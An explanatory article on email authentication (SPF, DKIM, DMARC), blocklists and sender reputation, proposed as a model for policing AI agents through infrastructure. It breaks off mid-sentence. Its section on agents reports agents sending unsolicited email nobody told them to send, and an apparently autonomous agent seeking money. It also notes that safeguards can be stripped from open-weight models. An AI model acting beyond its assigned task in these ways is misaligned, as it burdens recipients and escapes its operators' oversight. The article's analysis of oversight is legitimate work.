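# Email sender authentication and the partial containment of spam as a model for policing AI agents

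## Why email let anyone pose as anyone, and why this matters for AI agents

Email sender authentication is a set of methods that receiving mail servers use to check which internet domain a message really came from. Mail operators developed it mainly because of spam, or unsolicited bulk email. They combine it with records of each sender's past behavior, and they can refuse or disconnect senders who behave badly. These measures don't give operators control over the software that spammers run, but they have kept a great deal of spam, though by no means all of it, from reaching its targets.

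Engineers are now building similar checks for AI agents, AI systems that act on the internet on someone's behalf. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of how email works.

### One message, from sender to recipient

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) sets out a later revision of the standard and illustrates it with a message from Smith at bar.com to Jones, Green and Brown at foo.com.

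Typically, Smith's mail program hands the message to an outgoing server at bar.com. To find out where foo.com receives mail, that server consults the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that maps domain names to addresses and other records. Whoever runs a domain decides what its records contain. MX ("mail exchanger") records name the machines that accept mail for the domain and give each a preference number. The sending server tries the machine with the lowest number first. A further lookup turns the machine's name into an IP address, the number the network uses to find it.

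The bar.com server opens a connection to that address, and the two machines exchange short commands and numbered replies. The sending server gives its own name, then gives a sender address in the MAIL FROM command. The receiving server replies with code 250, meaning OK. The sending server then names each recipient in a separate RCPT TO command. The receiving server accepts Jones and Brown, but Green has no mailbox at foo.com, so it replies with 550, a permanent refusal. After the DATA command, the sending server transmits the message, including its headings, and marks the end with a line that holds only a full stop. Once the receiving server replies 250 to the message, it is responsible for either delivering it or reporting the failure.

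Every server along the way adds a "Received" line at the top of the message, recording which machine passed it on and when. Buttondown's *Email was into agents before they were cool* points out that Gmail adds one even to messages between two Gmail users, which never leave Google.

### Two sender addresses, neither of them checked

Smith's message carries two sender addresses. Servers send error reports to the envelope address, which is given in the MAIL FROM command and which recipients rarely look at. Mail programs display the visible address, which is in the From line and travels inside the message after the DATA command. The two are like the return address on an envelope and the letterhead on the sheet inside. An SMTP server never compares them, just as a postal worker never compares the return address with the letterhead. According to Klensin, there is "no inherent relationship" between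 the two addresses, and receiving systems should not try to deduce one.

Nothing in the original protocol verifies either address. Suppose a forger wants Jones to believe that a message comes from a bank. The forger uses any program that can issue SMTP commands to connect to foo.com's server, gives the bank's address in MAIL FROM, puts the bank's name and address in the From line, and sends the message. Every command is valid, so the server has no reason under the protocol to refuse the message. Klensin thinks that even "fairly casual users" can fool a naive recipient this way, and that fooling an expert is only somewhat harder. If the message bounces, the error report goes to the bank. RIPE's *Good Practice For Combating Unsolicited Bulk Email*, a guide for internet service providers, mentions senders who deliberately had error reports sent to third parties, seriously inconveniencing them.

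Klensin calls efforts to stop people from entering any address but their own "largely misguided", because people can have honest reasons to use a different one. An assistant may send mail for a manager, or a company may want replies to go to a special address. So by 2008 the gap was partly deliberate, no longer just an oversight from 1982. Klensin argues in the standard that real security has to come from digital signatures on the message, and that the transport protocol should not break useful features for a little more protection.

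Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (an MTA, or mail transfer agent, is a mail server), graded the parts of the SMTP conversation by how far an operator should trust them. The name in the greeting and the MAIL FROM address were both "easily and often forged". The recipient's address was correct, or at least intended, since spam sent to the wrong address would not reach its target. The IP address of the connecting machine was also reliable, because the conversation could not take place unless replies reached that machine. A receiver in 1999 therefore knew which machine had connected to it, but little else about the sender.

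Some operators looked up the domain of the MAIL FROM address in DNS and refused mail if the domain did not exist. This worked against early spam programs, which made domains up. Lindberg expected it to work much less well against later ones, which would use existing addresses. The lookup does not check whether the sender has any right to use the domain.

### Open relays

Even a genuine IP address was of limited use if the machine belonged to a bystander, as it often did in the 1990s. The reason goes back to 1982, when Jonathan Postel wrote the first SMTP specification for a network made up mostly of military installations, universities and corporate laboratories. According to CircleID's *History of SMTP*, there were few enough participants that they could recognise each other. Connections were slow and unreliable, so getting the mail through mattered more than security. Much of the policing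 relied on people knowing each other. In 1978 a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation had sent an advertisement to around 400 users of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. A representative of the network made the marketer promise not to do it again, and nobody sent another for a long time.

In the same spirit, most administrators ran their servers as open relays, which forwarded mail from anyone to anyone, so a machine with better information could make up for another's faulty configuration. According to RIPE, DNS and better connections removed the need for open relays, but mail programs kept the function. Bulk senders then discovered that they could give a stranger's server one message with a long list of recipients and have it make and deliver all the copies. The stranger paid for the work, and the spam came from the stranger's IP address, so anyone who blocked that address also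 blocked legitimate mail from the server's usual users. Suing was also hard because the parties could be in different countries. Lindberg gives the example of a sender in the United States using an innocent relay in Sweden to reach recipients in the United States.

Operators closed their relays quickly once they understood the problem. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) reports five surveys by the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association. Each survey tried to send a test message to an unrelated address through each of 500 randomly chosen mail servers. In January 1998, 259 of the 500 delivered it. The count was 182 that July, 88 a year later, 32 in January 2001 and 2 in August 2002. The consortium drew its samples from addresses on its own mailing lists, and those subscribers' servers were probably better run than most. But the security firm NTA Monitor found a similar decline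 among corporate servers in Britain. LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out* reports that the vulnerable share there fell from 91 per cent in 1997 to 1 per cent a few years later.

Spam did not fall with the number of open relays. In the last 18 months of the surveys, the amount that a typical user received rose significantly, and Hoffman concluded that the volume of spam had nothing to do with how many relays were open. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, since nobody knows how much spam there would have been with the relays still open, but they do show that closing relays was not enough. Lindberg had predicted three years earlier that if 99 per cent of servers refused to relay, spammers would find the remaining 1 per cent or connect directly to each recipient's server, though this would cost them more. The more modest hope behind closing the relays was that spammers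 would have to send from their own machines, where receivers could identify and block them.

### Who pays for bulk mail

Spammers took this trouble because sending in bulk cost them almost nothing. Hambridge and Lunde (1999), in *DON'T SPEW*, put the cost of an average commercial paper mailing in the United States at about $1.00 per addressee, and that of bulk email at about a hundredth of a cent, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. A seller who makes $10 on each order therefore needs one buyer in every ten recipients to break even by post, but only one in every 100,000 by email. This gave paper mailers a reason to pay for good address lists and remove bad entries, which hardly any bulk emailers bothered to do. Asking to be taken off a list usually brought more spam. When testers sent removal requests from accounts that nobody had ever used, over 80 per cent of the requests led to a flood of it.

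Recipients and their providers bore the rest of the cost. According to Templeton, spam exists because email is so cheap to send, partly because each end of an internet connection pays its own expenses. In the 1990s many recipients paid by the minute to download their mail, including spam, and their providers paid to store it. Lindberg calculated that one 10-kilobyte message sent to 10,000 customers of the same provider would take up 100 megabytes, and that 40 such mailings would fill the best disks of the day. According to Hambridge and Lunde, an overload of spam knocked out or badly slowed a large provider's mail every few months. The provider then usually spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on new equipment, which customers ended up paying for. Disks and bandwidth have since become far cheaper for both senders and receivers, so the imbalance has remained.

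Unlike email, a paper letter can be sent only by buying a stamp and handing the letter to a heavily regulated postal service, as Levine (2024) notes in *Every spam is sacred, was Endliss misconceptions*. Levine thinks postage for email would be a bad idea, and points out that a post office generally has to deliver all legal mail, a drawback that admirers of the postal model tend to miss, since much spam is legal. Email operators have no such duty. Klensin writes that a server may refuse mail "for any operational or technical reason that makes sense" to its owner, but warns that too much refusal would threaten the ability of anyone to write to anyone, which is a large part of what makes email useful. No authority could make spammers stop, but every receiver could refuse their mail, and most of what operators did afterwards builds on that right.

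The first blocklists, published lists of addresses from which receivers may refuse mail, appeared in the late 1990s. Between 2003 and 2007 engineers proposed SPF and DKIM, two ways of tying a message to a domain through DNS records. DMARC followed in 2012 and connected their results to the visible From line. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require such authentication from bulk senders to their users, and Microsoft did the same in 2025.

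### Agents, operators and open-weight models

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or using websites. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. An agent with an email account can send unwanted mail even when no spammer is directing it. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* describes a group of agents that were given the goal of doing random acts of kindness and access to a Google Workspace account. Nobody told them to use email, but they sent unsolicited messages of appreciation to developers and educators.

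In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier published a message whose sender claimed to be "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one" (Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models). The sender said it had full control of a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, a metered budget for using the model, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. It also listed some rules, including never to claim to be human. All of this may be true, but a person could have typed the same words, and Schneier cannot tell from the email alone. Receivers in the 1990s likewise could not tell from the From line who had really sent a message.

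Claude is a closed model, which means that it runs on computers Anthropic controls or contracts for, and customers reach it through accounts. If an agent built on it misbehaves, Anthropic can refuse the requests or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it outside the developer's control. An operator with suitable hardware then needs neither an account with the developer nor a metered budget. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that such models cannot be recalled once released and that people with the technical access can strip out their safeguards. Another summary, IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder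 to prevent and to trace.

Model-level control means limits built into a model, such as trained refusals, or limits on who may have it, such as restricted release. How much these limits can achieve is disputed. Email suggests an alternative, infrastructure policing, in which the services and networks that agents use identify, limit or refuse them, whatever model they run. The agent that wrote to Schneier, if it was an agent, needed a server, a wallet and a way to send mail, and it would still have needed all three with a downloaded model. Mail operators could never recall spam software. They worked at the receiving end, and later targeted the networks, hosts and banks that spammers depended on. Once a capable model can be downloaded and its developer can no longer switch it off or restrain it, can the services that agents depend on police them instead?

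## Sender authentication: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Receivers in the 1990s could not tell whether a sender had the right to use the domain in the sender's address. With SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the domain's owner publishes in DNS the information needed to check this, so receivers need no prior arrangement with the sender. Suppose a bank owns the domain bank.example and sends an email to Jones at foo.com.

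### SPF: a list of permitted servers

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain owner lists in DNS the servers that may send mail for the domain. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, sets out the current version. The bank might publish this text record at bank.example:

```
v=spf1 mx ip4:192.0.2.16/28 -all
```

The opening "v=spf1" marks the text as an SPF record. The term "mx" permits the machines that receive the bank's mail. The next term permits the 16 IP addresses from 192.0.2.16 to 192.0.2.31. Its "/28" means the first 28 of an address's 32 bits must match, while the last four can vary. The last term, "-all", matches every other address, and its minus sign means those addresses fail.

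The bank adds nothing to the message. When a machine connects to foo.com and gives an address at bank.example in the MAIL FROM command, foo.com's server fetches the domain's SPF record and checks the machine's IP address against each term from left to right until one matches. The sign in front of the matching term decides the result. A plus sign, or no sign, gives "pass" and a minus sign gives "fail". A tilde gives "softfail", meaning the machine probably has no permission, and a question mark gives "neutral", meaning the domain's owner takes no position. The server can also return "none" if the domain has no SPF record, "temperror" if a DNS lookup fails temporarily, and "permerror" if the record is faulty. Kitterman lets each receiver decide what to do with a result.

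A receiver can run this check before any of the message arrives. But the check covers only the envelope address (and, optionally, the name in the server's greeting), not the From line. A forger can register forger.example, publish an SPF record that permits the forger's own server, give an address at forger.example in MAIL FROM, and still write the bank's address in the From line. SPF then correctly returns a pass for forger.example.

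### DKIM: a signature on the message

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) puts the evidence in the message. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describe it as a way for the owner of a domain to claim "some responsibility" for a message. The bank generates a pair of keys. Its mail server keeps the private key and signs with it. The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so the bank can safely publish it in DNS, in this case at may26._domainkey.bank.example:

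```
v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkqh...
```

For each outgoing message, the server computes a hash of the body, a short value that changes if anyone alters the text. It then signs this hash together with a chosen set of headings, and adds the result to the top of the message:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=bank.example; s=may26;
    h=from:to:subject:date; bh=2jUSOH9Nhtv...; b=Kq7fLw3xTz...
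```

foo.com's server uses the domain (d) and the selector (s) to look up the public key. It hashes the body it received, compares the result with the value in "bh", and uses the key to check the signature in "b". If both checks succeed, someone with the bank's private key signed the message, and nobody has since changed the body or the headers listed under "h".

The signature stays valid whichever machine delivers the message, which is an advantage over SPF. But DKIM doesn't establish who wrote the message either, because the signer may be the author's organisation, a relay or an agent. Herr and Levine (2026) point out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* that a message can carry a valid signature from any domain, including a criminal's. A missing signature isn't much of a warning, because DKIM gives foo.com no way to find out whether the bank signs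 all of its mail.

### DMARC: a link to the visible address

DMARC ties both checks to the address that Jones sees. The bank publishes a further record, at _dmarc.bank.example:

```
v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example
```

The "p" tag holds the bank's policy for mail that fails, and "rua" gives an address to which receivers can send summary reports, ideally every day. When a message arrives, foo.com's server goes through these steps:

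1. It takes the domain from the From line.
2. It looks for a DMARC record at that domain and, if there is none, at the names above it. If it finds no record at all, DMARC does not apply.
3. It collects the domains for which SPF or DKIM returned a pass. For SPF, only the domain in MAIL FROM counts.
4. It compares each of them with the domain in the From line. If at least one is aligned, the message passes. Otherwise it fails.
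5. If the message fails, the server takes the policy into account in deciding what to do.

Domain alignment (which has nothing to do with AI alignment) can be strict or relaxed. Strict alignment means that the two domains are identical. For relaxed alignment they only need the same organisational domain, which is usually the name that somebody registered, such as example.com. The suffix .com doesn't count, since anyone can register a name under it. The domain owner chooses the mode, and according to Herr and Levine nearly all owners find relaxed alignment sufficient. Their examples run as follows:

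| Domain that passed SPF or DKIM | Domain in the From line | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| news.example.com | news.example.com | strict |
| foo.example.com | news.example.com | relaxed |
| foo.example.net | news.example.com | none |

The owner can choose one of three policies. With "none", the owner states no preference and usually just collects reports, which show who is sending mail in the domain's name. With "quarantine", the owner regards failing mail as suspicious, and receivers typically put it in the spam folder. With "reject", the owner regards a failure as a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid. Engineers say that a domain with either of the last two policies is "at enforcement". All three policies are requests, so the receiver may still accept mail that fails or refuse mail that passes.

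### Three messages to Jones

Suppose a forger sends Jones a message with the bank's address in both MAIL FROM and the From line. The forger's machine is not on the bank's list, so SPF fails. The forger doesn't have the bank's private key, so the message has no valid signature from bank.example. Without an SPF or DKIM pass that aligns with the From line, the message fails DMARC. The bank's policy is "reject", so Foo.com's server can answer with code 550, the same permanent refusal it gave for Green's missing mailbox. The message still fails DMARC if the forger puts forger.example in MAIL FROM and signs with a key for that domain. SPF and DKIM then both pass, but for forger.example, which does not align with bank.example.

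A fraudster can instead register bank-alerts.example and publish an SPF record, a DKIM key and a DMARC record with a policy of "reject" for it. The message to Jones then passes all three checks because it comes from a permitted server, carries a valid signature, and uses the same domain throughout. Seidita's *Email Spoofing and Domain Impersonation* describes a fraud of this kind from April and May 2025. Attackers posed as an American executive, using a domain almost identical to that of a genuine supplier, and persuaded an Indian bioscience company to send them about €400,000. The authorities later recovered much of the money.

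A criminal who has stolen an employee's password at a genuine company doesn't need a new domain. The criminal logs in and writes to Jones from the employee's account. The company's server sends and signs the message like any other, so it also passes. In January 2026 *The Register* reported that criminals had sent 600 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, from compromised Microsoft accounts at energy firms.

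| Message to Jones | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forger uses the bank's domain in both addresses | fail | no valid signature | fail |
| Forger uses own domain in the envelope, the bank's in the From line | pass | pass | fail |
| Fraudster uses a look-alike domain with correct records | pass | pass | pass |
| Criminal uses a hijacked account at a genuine company | pass | pass | pass |

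A DMARC pass therefore proves that a message came through a server, or was signed with a key, that the owner of the visible domain had authorised. It doesn't prove that the owner is honest or that the right person was logged in. Nor does it cover the part of the address before the @ sign, so a message from one employee of the bank could carry a colleague's address and still pass. Herr and Levine also exclude the display name, which is the free text, such as "Your Bank", that many mail programs show in place of the address. The checks work the same way whether a person, a script or an AI agent wrote the message.

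When a message passes authentication, the receiver can reliably link it to a domain, add it to that domain's record, and use the record to judge the domain. Kitterman expects this to work better than judging IP addresses, because domains tend to stay the same for longer. A failure is harder to interpret. Receivers shouldn't hold it against the domain in the From line, since someone may have forged it, but they can't assume forgery either, because a good deal of genuine mail also fails.

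### Why genuine mail fails

Forwarding is the most common cause. Suppose Jones gave the bank an old university address, which relays everything to foo.com. The bank's message then reaches foo.com from a university machine that isn't on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails unless the university rewrites the envelope address. The bank can't add every forwarder to its list, because there are too many and it doesn't know who they are. The DKIM signature usually survives if the university doesn't change the message. Herr and Levine therefore forbid domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone. But even a valid signature doesn't help if the receiver refuses mail as soon as SPF fails, before the message and its signature have arrived. The bank's DMARC reports won't show that loss, because the receiver never received the From line.

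Mailing lists do more damage because they change the messages they forward. A list may add its name to the subject or a footer to the text, and either change can break the author's signature. The list can sign the message again, but with its own domain, which does not align with the author's. If the author's domain has a "reject" policy, some subscribers' servers will refuse the message. The list software may treat these refusals as a sign that the subscribers' addresses no longer work and unsubscribe them.

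Under the standard, receivers are not to reject mail solely because of a "reject" policy, and domains whose users post to lists should not publish such a policy. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail, and think it unlikely that "any advice in this document will change that". List operators have instead adapted their software to replace the author's address with one at the list's own domain, so that bob@example.com may become bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The mail passes, but readers see a less accurate From line than before.

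In a DKIM replay attack, a spammer opens an account with a respected mailbox provider, sends one message to an address they control, and receives a copy with the provider's signature. The spammer then sends that copy to a million other people from rented machines. The signature covers the body and the listed headers but not the recipients in the envelope, so it remains valid on every copy. Each copy also passes DMARC because the From line still contains the provider's domain.

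Problems also arise when companies hire outside services to send newsletters, invoices or support replies. To authorise a service under SPF, a company adds an "include" term to its record, which brings in the service's list of addresses. The service's other customers send from the same addresses, so unless the service checks which domains each customer may use, one customer can send mail in another's name and pass both SPF and DMARC. Herr and Levine warn that many domain owners have published SPF records covering extremely broad ranges of addresses, and urge them to review these records.

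Using several services can also make a record too complicated to evaluate. Kitterman limits an SPF check to ten terms that require DNS lookups, counting those inside included records, and a record that exceeds the limit produces a permerror. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports that 2.6 per cent of the popular web domains with SPF records had lookup failures of this general kind in an August 2026 scan. A record can also break without its owner changing it, if a service changes its own records.

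Finally, the DNS answer can be too big. Kitterman advises domain owners to keep it within 512 bytes, the traditional limit for a single DNS packet, because some systems handle longer answers badly. A receiver that asks for the SPF record gets every text record under the same domain name, including the many that companies add to prove to online services that they own the domain.

Hager and Petrlic, in a paper for the NDSS security symposium, investigated why receivers were rejecting mail that complied with every policy, often with apparently random temporary errors. They measured DNS records and found that some organisations, especially large ones, had accumulated so many verification records that the size of the DNS answers interfered with SPF. They traced other failures to DNS servers at Amazon Web Services and to Microsoft's Exchange Online, which has trouble with long answers. RSA keys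 longer than 2,000 bits are considered good practice for DKIM, but they can make the answer so large that mail goes undelivered.

### Revising the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, issued a revised version of DMARC in May 2026. The revision is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. It replaced the 2015 version, which was only informational. The basic test is unchanged. Among the smaller changes, domain owners can no longer ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail. They can instead set a test flag, which asks receivers to apply the next milder policy.

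An attempt to get legitimate forwarded mail delivered has been less successful. Under the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an experimental protocol, each forwarder recorded which checks a message passed on arrival and signed that record. Foo.com could then see that a message had passed DMARC when it reached the mailing list, before the list added its footer. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, propose ending the experiment. The cryptography worked, and ARC proved useful within single organisations, which already trusted their own servers. But on the open internet, anyone can sign a false record. A spammer could forge a message from the bank, add a signed record that it had passed every check, and forward it.

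Receivers therefore had to know which forwarders to trust. This would have required a reputation system for thousands of intermediaries, and in ten years nobody managed to build one for the whole internet. Even the early adopters kept their own lists of trusted forwarders. Adams and Levine give the main lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust". The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, and ARC remains in use. According to DMARCguard, an email-security vendor, Apple's iCloud requires ARC of bulk senders and Gmail of forwarders.

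Some of ARC's ideas are going into a redesign of DKIM called DKIM2. Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang (2025) give the reasons for the redesign in *DKIM2* and are also writing the specification. DKIM2 is not yet a standard. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) published their latest working draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, on 1 November 2026. A DKIM2 signature would cover the source and destination of each message, so a receiver could detect when someone had resent a signed message to people it was never meant for. According to the IETF-circulated summary of an earlier draft, a server that alters a message, such as one running a mailing list, would describe its changes and add its own signature to a chain, so the receiver could see who had changed what. The receiver would still need to decide which of those servers to trust.

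### How many domains use them

On 14 August 2026, Chenard scanned 99,300 of the 100,000 most popular web domains. Of these, 58.1 per cent had a DMARC record, and 64.0 per cent of those records had an enforcement policy of "quarantine" or "reject". About 37 per cent of all the scanned domains therefore enforced DMARC, while 21 per cent had a record without enforcing it. Chenard runs Palisade, an email authentication company, and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the records are public and others can repeat the count.

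Less popular domains do much worse. DMARCguard scanned about 5.5 million domains during 2026 and found only 12.8 per cent at enforcement. Domains that use a well-known mail service do better. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard found DMARC records at 89.4 per cent of domains that receive mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6 per cent of those that use Google Workspace, although the choice of service may not cause the difference. Some domains without a record probably never send mail, but they would still benefit from one because a forger can use their names just as easily.

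A DMARC record without enforcement gives limited protection. Seidita built a small test network of mail servers and sent forged messages through it. In one scenario the forgery reached its recipient because the domain's DMARC policy was set only to monitor. Domain owners have reasons to be cautious, since a strict policy can block their own newsletters and invoices if they have overlooked a service that sends them. Herr and Levine advise owners of domains whose users might post to mailing lists to spend at least a month on "none" and then as long on "quarantine" before they move to "reject". DMARC summary reports are supposed to guide owners through these steps, but 20.7 per cent of the domains with DMARC records in Chenard's scan gave no address to receive them, so their owners may have no way of knowing when it is safe to adopt a stricter policy.

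None of these figures measure how many receivers check the records, or how much forged mail they stop.

### Did authentication make forgery worse?

Some early supporters expected SPF to do much more than identify domains. Kulawiec (2025), in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al*, a post to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), recalls that the SPF home page once carried the sentence "Spam as a technical problem is solved by SPF." Kulawiec writes that spammers soon became by far the largest group of early adopters. He is writing from memory and gives no figures, but the story is plausible because a spammer with a new domain and one server can publish a correct record in minutes, while a large company must first find every machine and service that sends mail for it.

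At least some of the people behind these standards foresaw that spammers and phishers could authenticate their mail too. In *Re: SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al.*, Shein (2025) describes asking at the MIT Spam Conference in 2003 whether authentication would then only assure recipients that a message came from "Phishing R Us, Inc". The other keynote speaker agreed, but replied that the scheme would work because engineers would also develop reputation systems. Shein thinks too little came of this promise, because writing a clever standard is much easier than getting the whole internet to act on it, and because nobody had found a way to pay for the work. Large mailbox providers do now score senders, however.

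Kulawiec goes further than Shein and argues that SPF, DKIM and DMARC have made forgery much worse. Kulawiec accepts that criminals now find it hard to forge mail from a company's real domain, but argues that they don't need to. Look-alike domains are cheap, and the registrars that sell them and the companies that host them ask few questions. A list of domains that American investigators attributed to one operation, Funnull, has 332,696 lines. Many mail programs show only the sender's display name, so people have stopped looking at addresses. Companies have also taught their customers to trust any message with the right logo and to click on its links. Some mail programs mark authenticated messages as "verified", and users believe the mark, although a fraudster can get it for a look-alike domain as easily as a bank can for its own.

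Kulawiec adds hijacked accounts to this, and estimates that there are more than a billion of them. That total is little more than a guess. It assumes about 1.5 email accounts on each of at least 750 million hijacked computers, a number extrapolated from a 2007 remark that a quarter of all computers belonged to botnets (networks of hijacked machines under one party's control). But the problem is real. Kulawiec's follow-up of April 2026 lists recent cases in which criminals sent spam or scams through the genuine systems of Microsoft, the retailer Nordstrom and the customer-support company Zendesk. Kulawiec also predicts that criminals with access to someone's account will use AI to learn that person's style from old messages and imitate it in new ones, which will all pass authentication.

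The best answer to Kulawiec is that nearly all of these attacks would work at least as well without authentication. Criminals could still use look-alike domains and stolen passwords, and could also go back to forging the bank's real address. Archebelle-Smith, in *Email authentication*, an article for the mail provider Fastmail, accepts that a scammer with a convincing look-alike domain will pass, but argues that authentication makes impersonation considerably harder and more expensive. A scammer has to buy a domain and replace it once receivers start refusing its mail. Kulawiec doesn't compare the harm before and after authentication, and so hasn't shown that forgery became worse overall.

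Authentication itself could do harm only through the "verified" mark, which could make people trust a message they would otherwise have doubted. But none of the three standards requires mail programs to show such a mark, and one participant in the NANOG discussion noted that the mail program Thunderbird shows nothing about the results. John Levine, who co-edited the revised DMARC standard, opposes asking users to make security decisions on this basis, because long experience suggests that it mostly confuses them. He thinks authentication should feed a reputation system, which has information about the domain and can send bad mail to the junk folder, or refuse it, before anyone has to judge it.

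Judging mail by its domain's reputation works better against look-alike domains than against hijacked accounts. A new domain has no history, so a receiver can treat its mail with suspicion even if the mail passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Mail from a hijacked account benefits from the reputation the real company has built over years, so at first the receiver can judge it only by its content or by a sudden change in how much the account sends.

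## Blocklists and sender reputation

A receiver can learn from authentication whose mail it is handling, but to decide whether to accept that mail, it also needs to know how the connecting machine, or the domain that passed SPF or DKIM, has behaved before. A small company's mail server receives too little mail for its administrator to work this out alone, so the administrator usually relies on published blocklists. Large mailbox providers, which receive and store mail for users, handle enough mail to score senders themselves.

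### How a receiver consults a blocklist

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam or otherwise misbehaved. According to Levine's *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010), they first distributed it in a form that routers could use, so that a subscribing network dropped all traffic from a listed address. Many network managers wanted to refuse only the mail, so Rand and Vixie began to publish the list through DNS, which mail servers already used for other lookups. The list became known as the Real-time Blackhole List, and the organisation behind it as the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

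Later blocklists use the same method. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to foo.com's server, which uses a list published at bad.example.com. The server then takes these steps:

1. It reverses the four numbers of the address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
2. It adds the list's zone, the part of DNS that the list's operator controls. The result is 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. It asks DNS for the address record under that name. If the name doesn't exist, the machine isn't on the list.
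4. If the machine is on the list, the server gets a reply such as 127.0.0.2. This has the form of an IP address but is only a code.
5. The server can also fetch a text record that gives the reason for the listing, for example that the provider assigns the address to different customers from time to time.
6. It refuses the connection, often quoting the reason in its error message, or counts the listing towards an overall spam score.

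Blocklists reverse the address because DNS names put the most general part last. An operator can therefore use a single wildcard entry, `*.2.0.192.bad.example.com`, to list all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2. The codes begin with 127 because such addresses always refer to the computer that uses them, so a program that treats a code as a real address won't send traffic to someone else's computer.

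A blocklist check uses few server resources, since the server can refuse a message before receiving it or scanning it for viruses. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* gives another advantage of refusing a message during the connection. The sending machine then has to deal with the failure, whereas a filter that accepts a message and later tries to return it will often send it to an innocent third party whose address the spammer forged.

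Spamhaus runs several blocklists and estimates that its data protects billions of mailboxes. A receiver can query its main address lists together, and the code in the reply shows which of them contains the address:

| Reply | List | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.2 | Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | addresses that spammers appear to control or use, or that others provide to them |
| 127.0.0.3 | Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | addresses that automatic detection has linked to low-reputation mail |
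| 127.0.0.4 | Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | infected computers and members of botnets |
| 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 | Policy Blocklist (PBL) | addresses that should never deliver mail directly, such as home connections |

Mistakes in this arrangement can stop all of a receiver's mail. Spamhaus returns codes beginning with 127.255.255 when something is wrong with a query, for example because it came through a public DNS service. A server that treats every reply as a listing will reject all incoming mail. Levine describes a similar problem with an abandoned list. Somebody registered its old domain and pointed every name under it to a web server, so any lookup returned an address. As a safeguard, every list of ordinary IP addresses has to include 127.0.0.2 and leave out 127.0.0.1, and receivers can test both from time to time.

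### Getting on a list and getting off it

Many blocklist entries begin with a message to a spam trap, an email address that belongs to nobody and has never signed up for anything. Anyone who writes to it has guessed the address, harvested it or bought a bad list. Spamhaus runs automated tools at spam traps and at working mail servers, where they look for patterns typical of infected computers. Its researchers also investigate spam operations by hand. Other lists have accepted reports from users.

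MAPS was slow to list an address because its staff and volunteers first tried repeatedly to reach the people responsible and get the problem fixed. This was fair to an administrator who had made an honest mistake, but it let a spammer keep sending during the discussion. Automatic lists add the address first and rely on quick removal to limit the damage from mistakes. According to Spamhaus, a CSS listing is always based on several events and generally expires three days after the last detection.

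Removal from the SBL is harder because Spamhaus accepts requests only from the internet provider in charge of the address. The customer has to fix the problem, explain the fix to the provider, and persuade it to request removal. A provider that has a spammer as a customer therefore has to either deal with the spammer or leave the address on the list.

An address can be on the Policy Blocklist without ever having sent spam. People at home normally log in to their provider's mail server, which then delivers their messages. If a home computer connects directly to a stranger's mail server, there is a good chance it belongs to a botnet. Spamhaus' *Policy Blocklist (PBL)* puts the number of listed addresses at more than 1.4 billion, almost 40 per cent of the usable addresses in IPv4, the older and still common address system. Network owners add many of the ranges themselves, and Spamhaus stresses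 that the addresses are "not necessarily 'bad'". People who run a genuine mail server at home can ask for an exemption if their network allows it.

The Policy Blocklist reverses the usual burden of proof, but only for sending email. Spamhaus warns website owners not to use it to block visitors, because that would shut out large numbers of ordinary people.

### Reputation as a running estimate

A blocklist normally gives a yes or no for each sender. A large mailbox provider can keep a finer record, called a sender reputation, which estimates from past behaviour how likely a sender's next message is to be unwanted. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe Gmail's system in *The War Against Spam*. Gmail counted the spam and non-spam messages from each source, such as an IP address or a domain, based on automatic classification and on users' clicks on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". It turned these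 counts into a score and immediately marked mail from sources with very low scores as spam.

Taylor had published the method in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006), and Metro (2007) summarises it for a mailing list in *Gmail's spam filtering*. Each sender's score ran from 0 per cent, for those who sent only spam, to 100 per cent, for those who sent none. With example thresholds of 5 and 80 per cent, Gmail would treat all mail from senders below 5 as spam, accept all mail from senders above 80, and pass the rest to a statistical filter that examined each message. Most senders scored near one end or the other, so the filter handled only the unclear cases.

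In its simplest form the score is:

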